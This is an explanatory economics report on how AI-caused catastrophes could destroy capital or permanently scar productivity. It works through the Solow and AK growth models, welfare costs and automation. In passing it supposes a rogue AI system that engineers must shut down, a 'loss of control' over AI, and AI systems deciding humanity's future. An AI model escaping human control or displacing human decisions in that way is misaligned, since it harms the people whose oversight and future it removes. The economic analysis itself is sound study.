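# Permanent capital loss and scarring in economic models of AI-caused catastrophes

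## Growth setbacks, lasting damage and how their cost is measured

A catastrophe that humanity survives can set an economy back in two ways. Capital loss is the destruction of wealth that people can rebuild, such as machines, buildings, networks and computing hardware, while their knowledge and institutions stay as they were. Scarring is lasting damage to the economy's capacity to produce, which rebuilding alone does not repair. Economists have long studied both after wars, financial crises and storms. The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence too, because economists have begun to estimate the cost of catastrophes that AI might cause, and their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about the decades after the event.

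### A small economy

An example economy with a constant population produces 100 units of goods and services a year. This is its output, which for a real country is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). The economy uses 300 units of capital, meaning equipment and structures of every kind. People consume 79 of the 100 units and invest 21. Of the invested units, 15 replace the 5 percent of capital that wears out each year, and the other 6 increase the capital stock by 2 percent.

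Productivity is the amount of output that a given quantity of capital and labour produces. It depends on technical knowledge, skills, and how well firms and public institutions work. If productivity rises by 1.3 percent a year while capital grows by 2 percent, output also grows by 2 percent, a steady rate called trend growth.

A common formula relates output (Y) to productivity (A), capital (K) and labour (L): Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3). The exponent on K is the capital share, the percentage by which output falls when capital falls by one percent. One third is a standard value for it.

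If a disaster destroys 27 percent of the capital, output falls to 90 units, which is its former level multiplied by the cube root of 0.73. Output also falls to 90 if a different disaster leaves all the capital intact but lowers productivity by 10 percent. The two economies therefore have the same output figures in the year of the disaster.

### Four paths after the shock

The economy can follow several paths from 90 units. In the full recovery below, a tenth of the remaining gap closes each year. In the partial recovery, half of the gap closes at that pace and the other half never closes. The growth scar lowers annual growth from 2 to 1.5 percent.

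| Output | At once | After 5 years | After 25 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old path, no disaster | 100 | 110 | 164 | 724 |
| Full recovery | 90 | 104 | 163 | 724 |
| Partial recovery | 90 | 102 | 155 | 688 |
| Permanent level loss | 90 | 99 | 148 | 652 |
| Growth scar | 90 | 97 | 131 | 399 |

A full recovery needs a period of growth above trend, here 3.1 percent in the first year. After five years the economy is still 6 percent below its old path. After 25 years the gap is under 1 percent, and after a century it no longer shows in the output figures. The output lost in the meantime is never made up, and it totals about 122 units, more than a full year's output before the disaster.

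Partial recovery looks much the same at first, with the economy 8 percent below its old path after five years. By year 25 the rebound is nearly over, and the economy settles 5 percent below that path.

After a permanent level loss, growth returns at once to 2 percent but never exceeds that rate to make up the lost output. Output passes its old peak of 100 in the sixth year, which might be reported as a recovery, but it is still 10 percent below its old path after 5, 25 and 100 years. The country reaches each level of income a little over five years later than it would have. Because the economy keeps growing, the 10 percent gap widens in absolute terms, from 11 units in year 5 to 72 in year 100.

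A growth scar is hard to detect early. After five years, output is 12 percent below what it would have been, compared with 10 percent for the level loss. The gap grows to 20 percent after 25 years and 45 percent after a century.

Official documents use similar categories. The European Commission's *Impact of the current economic and financial crisis on potential output* (2009) distinguishes a "permanent level loss" from a "continuous widening output loss". Commission economists writing on VoxEU (2009) gave Mexico after 1994 and Sweden after 1991 as examples of full recovery, Korea after 1997 as an example of the level loss, and Japan after 1991 and Thailand after 1997 as examples of the widening loss. The Commission's own summary, however, uses Sweden as its example of a crisis with a lasting effect on the level of output. Whether a country counts as recovered appears to depend on where one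 draws the old trend line and how many years one includes.

The economy might also end up above its old path, which none of the four paths covers. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) lists two hypotheses from research on natural disasters in which this happens, either because rebuilding stimulates demand and innovation or because modern equipment replaces outdated equipment.

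### What was destroyed, and how long the gap lasts

A setback's cause and its duration are easily confused but have to be established separately. An event may destroy capital or lower productivity, and in either case the resulting gap in output may close quickly, slowly or not at all.

If attackers use AI to wreck power stations and data centres, but people rebuild them and output catches up, the economy has lost capital and then fully recovered. But the loss can also last. Under the "no recovery" hypothesis that Hsiang and Jina describe, families replace ruined homes with money they would otherwise have put into productive investment, and no rebound makes up the difference.

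Productivity losses can also be temporary or permanent. Suppose a faulty AI system corrupts firms' payment and logistics software, and they fall back on slower manual procedures. Productivity drops even though every machine is intact. If engineers repair the software within two years, productivity recovers. If firms never again trust automated systems enough to use them as before, the result is a level scar, a permanent fall in productivity after which output grows at the old rate on a lower path.

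Whether a loss of capital lowers output permanently depends on the growth model. In Robert Solow's model, investment rebuilds the missing capital, while in an AK model, where output is proportional to capital, the economy never catches up with its original path. The expression "permanent capital loss" combines the cause of the damage with its duration, so a reader can easily suppose that the duration follows from the cause.

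Capital loss and its permanence need different evidence. Inspectors can count ruined data centres within weeks, but supporting the claim that a loss is permanent takes decades of output figures, and even those may not settle it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, in a discussion of civilizational collapse, that non-recovery over a finite period does not prove that recovery is impossible.

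The phrase "growth continues as before" can also mislead. It may mean that the long-run trend is still 2 percent, which allows for several years of faster growth while people rebuild. It may also mean that growth is 2 percent in every year from the disaster onward, which rules out recovery by assumption, perhaps without the modeller intending it.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) deliberately leave open how a disaster causes economic loss. They write that one can think of generic disasters as "destroying a random part of the capital stock or reducing its productivity". Each such disaster permanently lowers consumption in their model, and since only consumption enters their calculation, they don't need to choose between the two causes. Researchers would need to specify the cause to study whether the loss could be recovered.

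Economists use "scarring" loosely. In the IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena apply it to any recovery in which growth returns to its long-run rate without a rebound. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, treats it as the recent name for hysteresis, the dependence of GDP on its history of past shocks. Both usages concern how long a loss lasts rather than its cause. To keep the two separate, it is better to reserve "scarring" for lasting damage to productive capacity that reinvestment alone does not repair, whether it is a level scar or a growth scar. "Permanent level loss" can then mean any path that stays a fixed percentage below the old one, whatever the cause.

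### Putting a number on the loss

Is a deep loss that heals worse than a shallow one that lasts? To answer, economists convert both into a single measure of welfare. They usually work with consumption, since people benefit from what they consume and only indirectly from what the economy produces. A standard formula adds up the welfare from consumption c in each year t:

W = Σ u(c_t) / (1 + ρ)^t, with u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

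The symbols ρ and γ stand for preferences, and most disputes about the cost of disasters come down to their values.

The **consumption equivalent** of an event or risk is the permanent percentage cut in consumption that would be equally bad. Lucas uses the same idea to compare policies in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 address to the American Economic Association. He measures the difference between two policies as the percentage by which consumption under the worse one would have to rise to make people indifferent between them. For example, an event that lowers consumption by 10 percent in every future year has a consumption equivalent of 10 percent. If it lowers consumption by 10 percent for only one year, the consumption equivalent is about 0.4 percent at a discount rate of 4 percent.

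The **discount rate**, ρ, is the annual rate at which the weight given to future welfare falls. At 4 percent, welfare a century from now counts for 2 percent as much as welfare today; at 1 percent, it counts for 37 percent. The choice of rate matters most for a growth scar, because its damage arrives late. *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2007) uses 5.2 percent, chosen so that the model would reproduce a risk-free interest rate of about 1 percent. A rate that fits financial markets may not be defensible for weighing generations against each other. Andrew Leigh, a politician and economist, observes in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that a 5 percent rate applied to human lives would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

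**Risk aversion**, γ, measures how strongly people dislike uncertain consumption. Offered an even chance of consuming 100 or 50, a person with γ = 1 would accept as little as 71 for certain, and a person with γ = 4 would accept 61. Lucas reports that values from 1 to 4 are in use, while Barro needs 3 to 4 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds.

The **intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES)**, which economists write as 1/θ, measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, annual spending growth rises by 2 percentage points for people with an IES of 2 and by 0.25 points for people with an IES of 0.25.

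In the formula above, γ sets both risk aversion and the IES, so a risk aversion of 4 implies an IES of 0.25. Barro uses a more general formula that separates the two, and sets the IES at 2 based on a microeconomic study. Older estimates from economy-wide data are mostly well below 1. Barro argues that these are biased toward zero, but the range of estimates is wide enough that a welfare figure is hard to interpret without knowing the IES used to calculate it.

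### The cost of an event and the value of removing a risk

The cost of a setback that has already happened is measured by comparing the economy's new path with its old one. If the new path is known, the cost depends on the discount rate and the intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES). The value of removing a risk also depends on how likely the event is and how much people dislike uncertainty. Martin and Pindyck define this value as the largest fraction of consumption that society would sacrifice, now and throughout the future, to eliminate the threat.

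Suppose a disaster that would permanently lower the level of consumption by 10 percent has a 1 percent chance of striking each year. Until it strikes, the threat lowers expected growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. In Barro's calibrated economy, that much growth is worth 2.1 percent of output. His formula also accounts for dislike of uncertainty and, with risk aversion at 4, values removing the threat at about 2.6 percent. Both 10 and 2.6 percent are correct consumption equivalents for the same kind of disaster, so a reader who sees only one figure has to find out whether it measures the loss after the disaster or the value of removing the risk beforehand.

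The best-known figures in this literature are estimates of what eliminating risk would be worth. Lucas put the gain from eliminating ordinary fluctuations in American consumption at 0.05 percent of consumption, assuming that consumption returns to trend after every shock. Barro modeled shocks as permanent and found that society would give up as much as 20 percent of GDP each year to eliminate rare disasters.

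### Setbacks and extinction

An AI-caused setback is a large economic loss from the failure or misuse of AI that humanity survives. There is no natural threshold for "large". Barro counted falls in GDP per person of at least 15 percent, called that threshold arbitrary, and found that lowering it to 10 percent made little difference to his results.

To count as a growth setback, a loss has to fall on the economy as a whole. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models an AI breakthrough in which the typical household's consumption falls by 25 percent while total consumption rises by 50 percent, because the owners of private AI firms take the entire gain and part of what the household used to consume. This is a disaster for the household, but it comes from a change in distribution, not a setback to output.

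Safety researchers sort events differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates "bounded" loss of control over AI, which is very costly but possible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, such as an event that ends in extinction. Most growth setbacks would count as bounded. But the paper uses "persistence" to mean how hard the harm is to interrupt, not how long output stays low. Engineers might shut down a rogue system in a week, but the damage to growth could last much longer.

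Consumption figures also leave out the loss of life. Martin and Pindyck note that the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic killed about 4 to 5 percent of the populations of Europe and the United States with minimal effect on GDP or survivors' consumption. Measuring a setback by its effect on output alone therefore understates the harm when many people die.

A consumption equivalent cannot measure the loss from extinction. It is the permanent cut in consumption that would leave people exactly as badly off, and after extinction there are no people and no consumption path to compare. If consumption after extinction is set to zero and γ is above 1, the formula gives a welfare of minus infinity, so even the slightest chance of extinction outweighs everything else. If welfare is set to zero instead, death counts as an improvement, because with γ above 1 the formula gives every living person negative welfare.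 AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity* from Chen's specification and set consumption after extinction to zero. In the preface, which he wrote himself, Chen remarks that "undefined" would be cleaner.

One repair is to add a constant to the formula so that ordinary life has positive welfare, and to set the welfare of death to zero. The constant represents the value of being alive, which no growth model can supply. Martin and Pindyck instead use the value of a statistical life, which researchers infer from the compensation people accept for small risks of death. Estimates range from 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, but Martin and Pindyck warn that people would pay far more to avoid certain death. Leigh's lecture represents extinction with a separate survival term, equal to 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, which multiplies the welfare of every later year. The size of the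 loss then depends on whether the lives of people not yet born count, a question that matters much less for a setback.

The hardest cases to classify fall between extinction and a setback. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and futures in which humans survive but are locked irreversibly into a drastically inferior state. Leigh likewise suggests that a catastrophe that permanently prevents recovery could be grouped with extinction. That may be right morally, but people who are alive and consuming still have an output path, so their loss is calculated as an extreme setback. No consumption equivalent, however, would capture what they lose if AI systems decide their future instead of humans.

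## When destroyed capital is rebuilt and when the loss is permanent

An economy that loses part of its capital also loses part of the output that pays for new capital. If output falls by a smaller percentage than capital does, saving at the usual rate exceeds what is needed to maintain the surviving capital, and the surplus rebuilds the rest. If output falls by the same percentage, there is no surplus. A loss of 30 percent of the capital stock is therefore temporary in the Solow model and permanent in the AK model.

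### Recovery in the Solow model

Robert Solow published his growth model in 1956, and most textbooks still start from it. In its usual form, output is

Y = K^a · (A · L)^(1−a)

where a is the capital share. Technology, A, multiplies only labour here, so with a share of one third, technology growth of 2 percent has the same effect as the example economy's productivity growth of 1.3 percent. People invest a constant fraction s of output. Technology grows at rate g and the population at rate n whatever happens to the capital, which rules out scarring by assumption.

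If a disaster destroys 30 percent of the capital, output immediately falls by 1 − 0.7^a, where a is the capital share. With a share of one third, output falls by 11 percent. Some economists also count education and skills as capital, which raises the share to about two thirds. Output then falls by 21 percent, provided the disaster destroys skills in the same proportion as machines.

The speed of recovery takes a little more work. McQuinn and Whelan (2006), in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, derive it from the ratio of capital to output, X = K/Y. Capital grows at the rate s/X − d, where d is the fraction that wears out each year. Output grows at a times that rate plus (1 − a) times (n + g). Subtracting output growth from capital growth gives the growth rate of the ratio:

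growth of X = (1 − a) · (s/X − n − g − d)

The ratio stops changing when it reaches X* = s/(n + g + d). Multiplying both sides of the equation by X then gives

yearly change in X = (1 − a)(n + g + d) · (X* − X)

A fixed fraction of the remaining gap in capital closes each year. This fraction is (1 − a)(n + g + d), where a is the capital share, n is population growth, g is technology growth and d is depreciation. The output gap closes at about the same speed. With population growth of 1 percent, technology growth of 2 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the fraction is 5.3 percent for a capital share of one third, and the gap halves in about 13 years. For a share of two thirds, the fraction is 2.7 percent and the gap halves in about 26 years. A higher capital share therefore slows the recovery, and it also makes the initial fall in output deeper.

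The example economy has 300 units of capital and produces 100 units of output. Now that its population grows too, it has to invest 24 units a year, 15 to replace worn-out capital and 9 to let the stock grow by 3 percent. After the disaster it has 210 units of capital, which need only 16.8 units of investment to grow at that pace. Output has fallen to 88.8 units, but the economy still invests 24 percent of it, or 21.3 units. With the surplus of 4.5 units, capital grows by 5.1 percent in the first year and output by 3.7 percent, compared with 3 percent for both in normal times. If the capital share were two thirds, the surplus would be only 2.1 units.

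Empirical estimates offer only a rough check on these speeds. Economists often cite a convergence rate of 2 percent a year, which implies a half-life of 35 years. McQuinn and Whelan found a rate of about 7 percent, or a half-life of 10 years, using data on 96 countries from 1960 to 2000. They argue that the usual method, which tracks output per worker, makes differences in technology growth look like slow convergence. They avoid this by tracking the capital-output ratio instead. Both figures come mainly from ordinary differences in investment and population growth, but a catastrophe could disrupt saving and construction far more.

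In the Solow model, the economy returns to its old path only if people save at the same rate as before. If the disaster permanently lowered saving from 24 to 20 percent of output, the capital-output ratio would settle at 2.5 instead of 3. Output would then stay about 9 percent below its old path, even with no damage to technology.

### Why an AK economy does not catch up

In an AK model, output is Y = A · K, where K is capital and A is constant. The formula has no separate term for labor, so economists who use it usually define capital very broadly. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, include human capital, patents, know-how, brand value and the organization of firms. Doubling all of these along with the machines might well double output, even though doubling the machines alone would not.

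Suppose the example economy works this way, with A equal to one third. Losing 30 percent of its capital lowers output from 100 to 70. People still invest 24 percent of output, which is now 16.8 units, exactly enough for the remaining 210 units of capital to grow by 3 percent. Growth immediately resumes at its old rate, so output stays 30 percent below the path it would have followed without the loss.

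The table shows how far, in percent, output remains below its old path after the same 30 percent loss. Every row assumes that, without the disaster, investment would equal 8 percent of the capital stock each year.

| Capital share | At once | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 21 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
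| 95 percent | 29 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| 100 percent (AK) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Barro, in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets*, built disasters into an AK model in 2006 by treating them as random depreciation. He pictures capital as fruit trees and investment as seed. In most years a small, steady fraction of the trees dies. With a low probability, p, a disaster also wipes out a large fraction, b. The stock of trees in the following year is

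K(t+1) = K(t) + I(t) − (d + v) · K(t)

where v is zero in a normal year and b in a disaster year. In the numerical example that Barro gave a year later, normal depreciation is 5 percent and people invest 7.5 percent of the capital stock each year, so capital grows by 2.5 percent in a year without a shock. If a disaster destroys 30 percent, total depreciation is 35 percent, and the stock shrinks by 27.5 percent. The next year it grows by 2.5 percent again.

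In the AK model, people don't save more after a disaster to catch up, because an extra unit of capital yields A both before and after it, and the chance of another disaster is unchanged. Households are 30 percent poorer but face the same returns and risks, so they make the same choices on a smaller scale, and consumption and investment both fall by 30 percent. In the Solow model, they would have a reason to save more, because each surviving machine has more workers to operate it. An extra unit of capital in the example economy yields 11.1 percent a year before the disaster and 14.1 percent after it.

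Households are physically able to rebuild, since Barro assumes that new trees grow as fast as people care to plant them, an assumption he calls unrealistic. If households in the example economy raised their saving from 24 to a little over 29 percent of output for twenty years, they would return to the old path. But the same extra saving would have put them on a higher path if no disaster had happened, and they did not think it worthwhile then. The disaster gives them no new reason to save more, so the loss is permanent in this model.

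That argument depends on expectations staying the same. If a disaster convinced people that more would follow, they would change how much they save, which in an AK model changes the growth rate. Whether they would save more or less depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. With a value of 2, fear of disasters discourages investment, and in Barro's calculation removing all disaster risk raises investment from 7.5 to 9.2 percent of capital. With a value below 1, the same fear makes people save more.

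In another version of Barro's model, the number of trees is fixed and a disaster permanently lowers the fruit each tree bears. This is a level scar in this report's terms. Output and consumption follow the same path in both versions as long as investment stays a fixed proportion of capital.

Because the broad definition of capital includes skills and know-how, losing 30 percent of machines can mean losing a much smaller share of total capital. If machines make up a third of all capital, and a disaster destroys 30 percent of them but no skills or know-how, the economy loses 10 percent of its capital. Once people have shifted investment towards machines to restore the old balance, the permanent loss is about 10 percent. Applying the full 30 percent to an AK model would overstate the damage threefold.

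Outside help can make up for lost capital even in an AK economy. *Natural Disasters and Growth* (Manuelli and Vizcaino 2021, preliminary) models a country with two kinds of capital, in which foreign aid and insurance payments add directly to the wealth that survives a disaster, so a large enough payment puts the country back where it was. In a worldwide catastrophe, however, no undamaged economy would be left to send it.

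### What automation does to the capital share

The same algebra gives a more general rule that covers both models. The fraction of the gap that closes each year is one minus the capital share, times the ratio of gross investment to capital. In a steadily growing Solow economy that ratio equals n + g + d, which gives the earlier formula. In an AK economy the capital share is one, so none of the gap closes, however much people invest.

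AI could move an economy from one model towards the other. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek review what happens when machines can replace workers. The outcome depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. It is currently no higher than one, so a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. If AI raised it above one permanently, machines could expand output on their own, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero as capital accumulated.

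In their simplest case, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

Y = A · K + B · L

Here A is the output per unit of machines and B is the output per worker. A technical note by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses 0.5 as an example value for A. With that value, if people invest 24 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, a fully automated economy grows by 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7 percent a year.

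In such an economy, a disaster causes a larger permanent loss if it strikes later, when machines produce more of the output. Suppose machines and people each produce half of output, people's output stays constant, and a disaster destroys 30 percent of the machines. Total output falls by 15 percent. People can still save as much as before from their own work, which pays for some rebuilding. But their contribution soon becomes small next to that of the machines, and the gap stops closing at about 11 percent. If machines already produce nine tenths of output, the initial fall is 27 percent and the permanent gap is about 25 percent. Recovery is partial in both cases, even though the disaster leaves technology, skills and institutions intact.

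The same permanent percentage loss causes a shorter delay in an economy that grows faster. After a 30 percent loss, an AK economy that grows by 3 percent a year reaches each level of output about 12 years late. At 7 percent growth, the delay is about five years. Automation makes the percentage loss more lasting, but the faster growth it brings shortens the delay in reaching any given level of income.

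### Human tasks, land and continuing progress

Trammell and Korinek do not estimate how likely full automation is, and the case for permanent losses weakens considerably if automation remains incomplete. They describe an economy in which production requires many tasks, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Machines can do some tasks and only people can do the others. As machines accumulate, the human tasks become the bottleneck. They note that the income share of the slowest-growing factor then rises towards one, so labour's share would rise even if machines did most of the work.

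Their formula lets us calculate how much this matters. Suppose machines do 90 percent of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If each automated task has ten times as much capital as each human task has labour, the capital share is 47 percent, and losing 30 percent of the capital lowers output by 17 percent. If the ratio is a hundred to one, the capital share is 8 percent and output falls by about 3 percent. This second economy might look almost fully automated, yet it would recover faster than today's if investment were the same fraction of capital in both. The percentage of tasks that AI performs is therefore a poor guide to whether a loss of hardware would be permanent.

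People would be more of a bottleneck in some futures than in others. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026) treats full automation as the baseline but also describes futures in which it is impossible and human cognitive work still limits growth. Trammell and Korinek allow for new tasks to keep appearing, as they have so far, keeping labour in demand. They argue that new tasks cannot sustain that demand indefinitely if machines come to match every underlying human ability, because machines could then do those tasks too.

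Land and other natural resources set a different limit, since nobody can accumulate more of them. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income at under 5 percent. With a fixed land share of 5 percent, full automation raises the capital share from 33 to 95 percent. Destroyed capital is then always rebuilt eventually, but the table above suggests that the loss has a half-life of more than 170 years.

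Faster growth shortens the recovery considerably. In the land model, long-run growth equals overall productivity growth divided by one minus the capital share. Productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year, which supports 2 percent growth in output per person today, would support growth of about 27 percent. Sustaining that would require investing about 32 percent of the capital stock every year. The gap would close at 5 percent of that rate, or 1.6 percent a year, so closing half of it would take about 44 years. This is still more than three times as long as in the Solow economy with a capital share of one third. An economy that had only recently automated would invest less at first and so recover more slowly. But an economy growing at 27 percent would pass its old peak in little more than a year.

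The land model assumes that machines can substitute for land to some extent. If they could not, land would become the bottleneck, its share of income would rise towards one, and a loss of machines would eventually have little effect on output. Trammell and Korinek think land is unlikely to limit output this strictly in the foreseeable future. They point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But the power stations and mines that turn natural resources into something usable are capital, so a disaster could destroy those too.

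Technical progress does not repair the loss in a fully automated economy. Trammell and Korinek illustrate rising machine productivity with robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Starting from 100 robots, there are 200 after one year and 600 after two. If a disaster first destroys 30, there are 140 and then 420, which is still 30 percent fewer. Progress raises growth equally on both paths, so the percentage gap stays the same, although the time by which the damaged economy lags behind shrinks as growth accelerates. If the robots also do research, losing them slows technical progress too, and the gap can widen.

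### Short-lived hardware and copied software

In a Solow economy, destroying computing hardware generally changes little, because hardware wears out or becomes obsolete so quickly that firms would have replaced most of it within a few years. McQuinn and Whelan report that structures lose less than 2 percent of their value a year and equipment more than 10 percent. With a capital share of one third, the half-life of the gap would fall from 13 years to under five if all capital lost 20 percent a year and people invested enough to maintain the stock.

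With a capital share of 95 percent, the half-life of the gap would still be about 60 years, and in an AK economy the gap would never close. A chip that lasts five years would earn enough in that time to buy its replacement, which would then do the same. Destroying the chip therefore removes the whole line of replacements unless somebody pays for them out of other income. The Solow economy has plenty of other income because most output comes from labour, but in a fully automated economy all income comes from machines, so the disaster reduces income in the same proportion as the capital stock.

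In the recent economy, the size of the hardware stock matters more than how fast it wears out. According to Trammell and Korinek, spending on information-processing equipment was under 2 percent of American GDP in 2024. At 20 percent depreciation and 3 percent growth, this implies a stock worth less than 9 percent of a year's GDP. That is under 3 percent of all capital if capital is worth three years of output. By the Cobb-Douglas formula (Solow's production function above), losing the whole stock would lower output by about 1 percent. But the formula treats all capital as interchangeable. If banks, hospitals and power grids could not run without the lost machines, output would fall much further until people replaced them or found other ways to work.

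Software seems to offer a way out, since a surviving copy of an AI model can restore millions of others at almost no cost. Growiec's framework explains why this helps less than one might expect. In it, output requires both hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions, and neither can do much without the other. Digital software needs computers to run on, so the amount of useful work it does rises in proportion to computing hardware. When production is fully automated, output is proportional to capital:

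Y = K · F(1, A · ψ · χ)

The function F combines hardware and software, χ is the fraction of capital devoted to computing, and ψ is the amount of digital work that a unit of computing hardware supports. A is the stock of technical knowledge, including the code. If a disaster destroys 30 percent of all hardware and leaves the code untouched, A stays the same but output still falls by 30 percent. Backups would help much more when software is corrupted but the machines are intact, as in the earlier example of payment and logistics software.

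### The cost of rebuilding quickly

All the recovery times above assume that a unit of investment always yields a unit of new capital. In practice, firms that try to rebuild everything at once run short of builders, factory capacity and sites. Economists call the resulting expense an adjustment cost. Pindyck and Wang include it in an AK model by making the growth of capital equal to

i − ½ θ i² − d

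where i is investment as a fraction of the capital stock and θ sets how steeply costs rise. (This θ is unrelated to the one in the intertemporal elasticity of substitution.) As i rises, each additional unit of investment adds less capital. Machines that are already in place become worth more than they would cost to buy new. The ratio between the two values is Tobin's q, which is always one in Barro's model.

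In the Solow economy, this cost function delays recovery but does not prevent it. If the economy saves enough to keep its original growth rate and capital-output ratio, the half-life rises from 13 years to about 16 when installed capital is worth 1.5 times its replacement cost, and to nearly 20 when it is worth twice its replacement cost. Hardware that wears out quickly would therefore be rebuilt more slowly than its depreciation rate alone suggests, especially if the disaster had also destroyed the chip factories.

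In the AK economy of Pindyck and Wang, people invest a constant fraction of their capital even with adjustment costs, so these costs do not change the permanent percentage gap. They do increase the share of output needed to close the gap deliberately. Without them, the twenty-year programme of extra saving takes a little over 5 percent of output each year. With them, it takes nearly 9 percent if installed capital is worth 1.5 times its replacement cost when the programme begins.

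## How a catastrophe can lower productivity or growth for good

In the calculations so far, the disaster left technology, skills and institutions intact. If a catastrophe damages them, output can stay low even after people have replaced every machine. The damage also lowers investment, so the economy ends up with less capital than it would have otherwise.

### The output paths

Let A(t) be the path that productivity would have followed without the catastrophe. After a level scar of size b, productivity in every later year is

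(1 − b) · A(t)

After a growth scar, productivity growth is lower by h in every later year, and t years after the event productivity is

e^(−h·t) · A(t)

where e is about 2.718. A catastrophe can cause both kinds of scar, and the two factors then multiply.

Economists who study recessions distinguish hysteresis from superhysteresis, a lasting fall in output growth. The think tank Bruegel (2015) traces the latter term to Laurence Ball. In *Inflation and Activity*, Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015) examined 122 recessions and found that many were followed by lower output or even lower growth.

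Output eventually falls by more than productivity does. Take the economy with 300 units of capital and 100 units of output, in which people invest 24 percent of output. If productivity falls by 30 percent, output drops to 70 at once and investment drops from 24 units to 16.8. Capital would need 24 units to keep growing by 3 percent, so it grows by only 0.6 percent in the first year and falls further behind its old path. This continues until capital is again three times output, the ratio at which normal saving supports normal growth. Substituting K = 3Y into Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3) and solving for Y shows that long-run output is proportional to A^1.5. Since

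0.7^1.5 = 0.586

output ends up about 41 percent below its old path. The gap is 34 percent after ten years and 38 percent after 25. After the loss of 30 percent of capital, by contrast, it would have shrunk from 11 to 3 percent over those 25 years. A growth scar that took half a percentage point off annual output growth would need 107 years to open a gap of 41 percent.

The exponent is 1/(1 − a), where a is the capital share, so with a share of two thirds the long-run loss would be 66 percent. In an AK economy, the same permanent fall in productivity permanently lowers the growth rate of output. With 24 percent of output invested and 5 percent depreciation, growth drops from 3 percent to 0.6 percent.

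These figures apply when productivity multiplies capital and labour together. In Solow's usual formula, technology multiplies only labour, so a 30 percent fall in technology lowers output by 21 percent at once and 30 percent in the long run. A modeller who borrows an estimate of lost productivity has to check which kind of productivity it measures.

### Lost skills

A catastrophe might kill or scatter the people who know how to run hospitals, chip factories or power grids. In Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, skills help determine the level of income. The paper cites a standard estimate that each year of schooling raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent. Average schooling in the United States rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. If a catastrophe reduced it to 9, output per worker would eventually fall by 18 to 24 percent, and growth would then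 return to its old rate.

Even that loss need not be permanent. If the schools survive, new generations will again complete 13 years of schooling and replace the less educated workers over a working lifetime. The loss becomes a level scar only if schooling stays worse.

A catastrophe could leave a growth scar if, as Robert Lucas assumed in 1988, what people learn in an hour of study is proportional to what they already know. In his model, spending less time on education lowers growth for good. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this assumption. It implies that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital as another child's learns twice as much per hour, and that countries with more schooling grow permanently faster.

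Even a catastrophe that kills no one can erode skills by causing long unemployment. As Cerra and colleagues explain, people who lose their jobs also lose knowledge specific to their old firm, and employers may take a long gap in employment as a sign of low productivity. The damage to a worker can last for life, but it is unlikely to lower total employment permanently because new workers eventually replace those affected. European unemployment stayed high for so long after the crises of the 1970s that economists began to speak of hysteresis, but it later fell.

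In some models, unemployment leaves a permanent level scar because workers add to the economy's knowledge by doing their jobs. A year of idleness then leaves less knowledge to build on. The scar is permanent only if knowledge carries over fully from one year to the next. If part of the benefit of experience fades each year, the effect of missing a year fades too.

### Fewer researchers and lost knowledge

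The choice between a level scar and a growth scar depends most on how research produces growth. A simplified version of the equation that Jones uses is

growth of A = c · R / A^β

where A is technology that multiplies labour, R is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances. Any number of people can use the same idea, so output per person depends on the total stock of ideas.

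If β is zero, growth is endogenous, meaning it depends directly on how much research people do. Halving the number of researchers then leaves a growth scar, because technology grows half as fast for as long as the number stays halved.

If β is above zero, growth is semi-endogenous. Halving the number of researchers still halves growth at first. But as technology falls behind its old path, improvements become easier to find than they would have been, and growth gradually returns to normal. In the long run A is proportional to R^(1/β), so the lasting damage is a level scar. With β at 3, Jones's figure for the whole American economy, technology ends up 21 percent below its old path.

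The table shows the percentage by which technology falls below its old path after half of all researchers are lost. In every row, technology would otherwise have grown 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers grows at the same rate after the loss as before.

| Model | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous (β = 0) | 5 | 12 | 22 | 39 | 100 |
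| Semi-endogenous (β = 0.2) | 5 | 12 | 22 | 38 | 97 |
| Semi-endogenous (β = 3) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 21 |

The value of β matters more here than what the model is called. If β is 0.2, as estimated for computer chips, the level scar would be hard to tell from a growth scar even with a century of data.

Most of the evidence favours a β above zero. Jones reviews his work with Bloom, Van Reenen and Webb, in which they found that American productivity growth was flat or falling while the number of researchers rose many times over. By the end of the period they studied, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. Their estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

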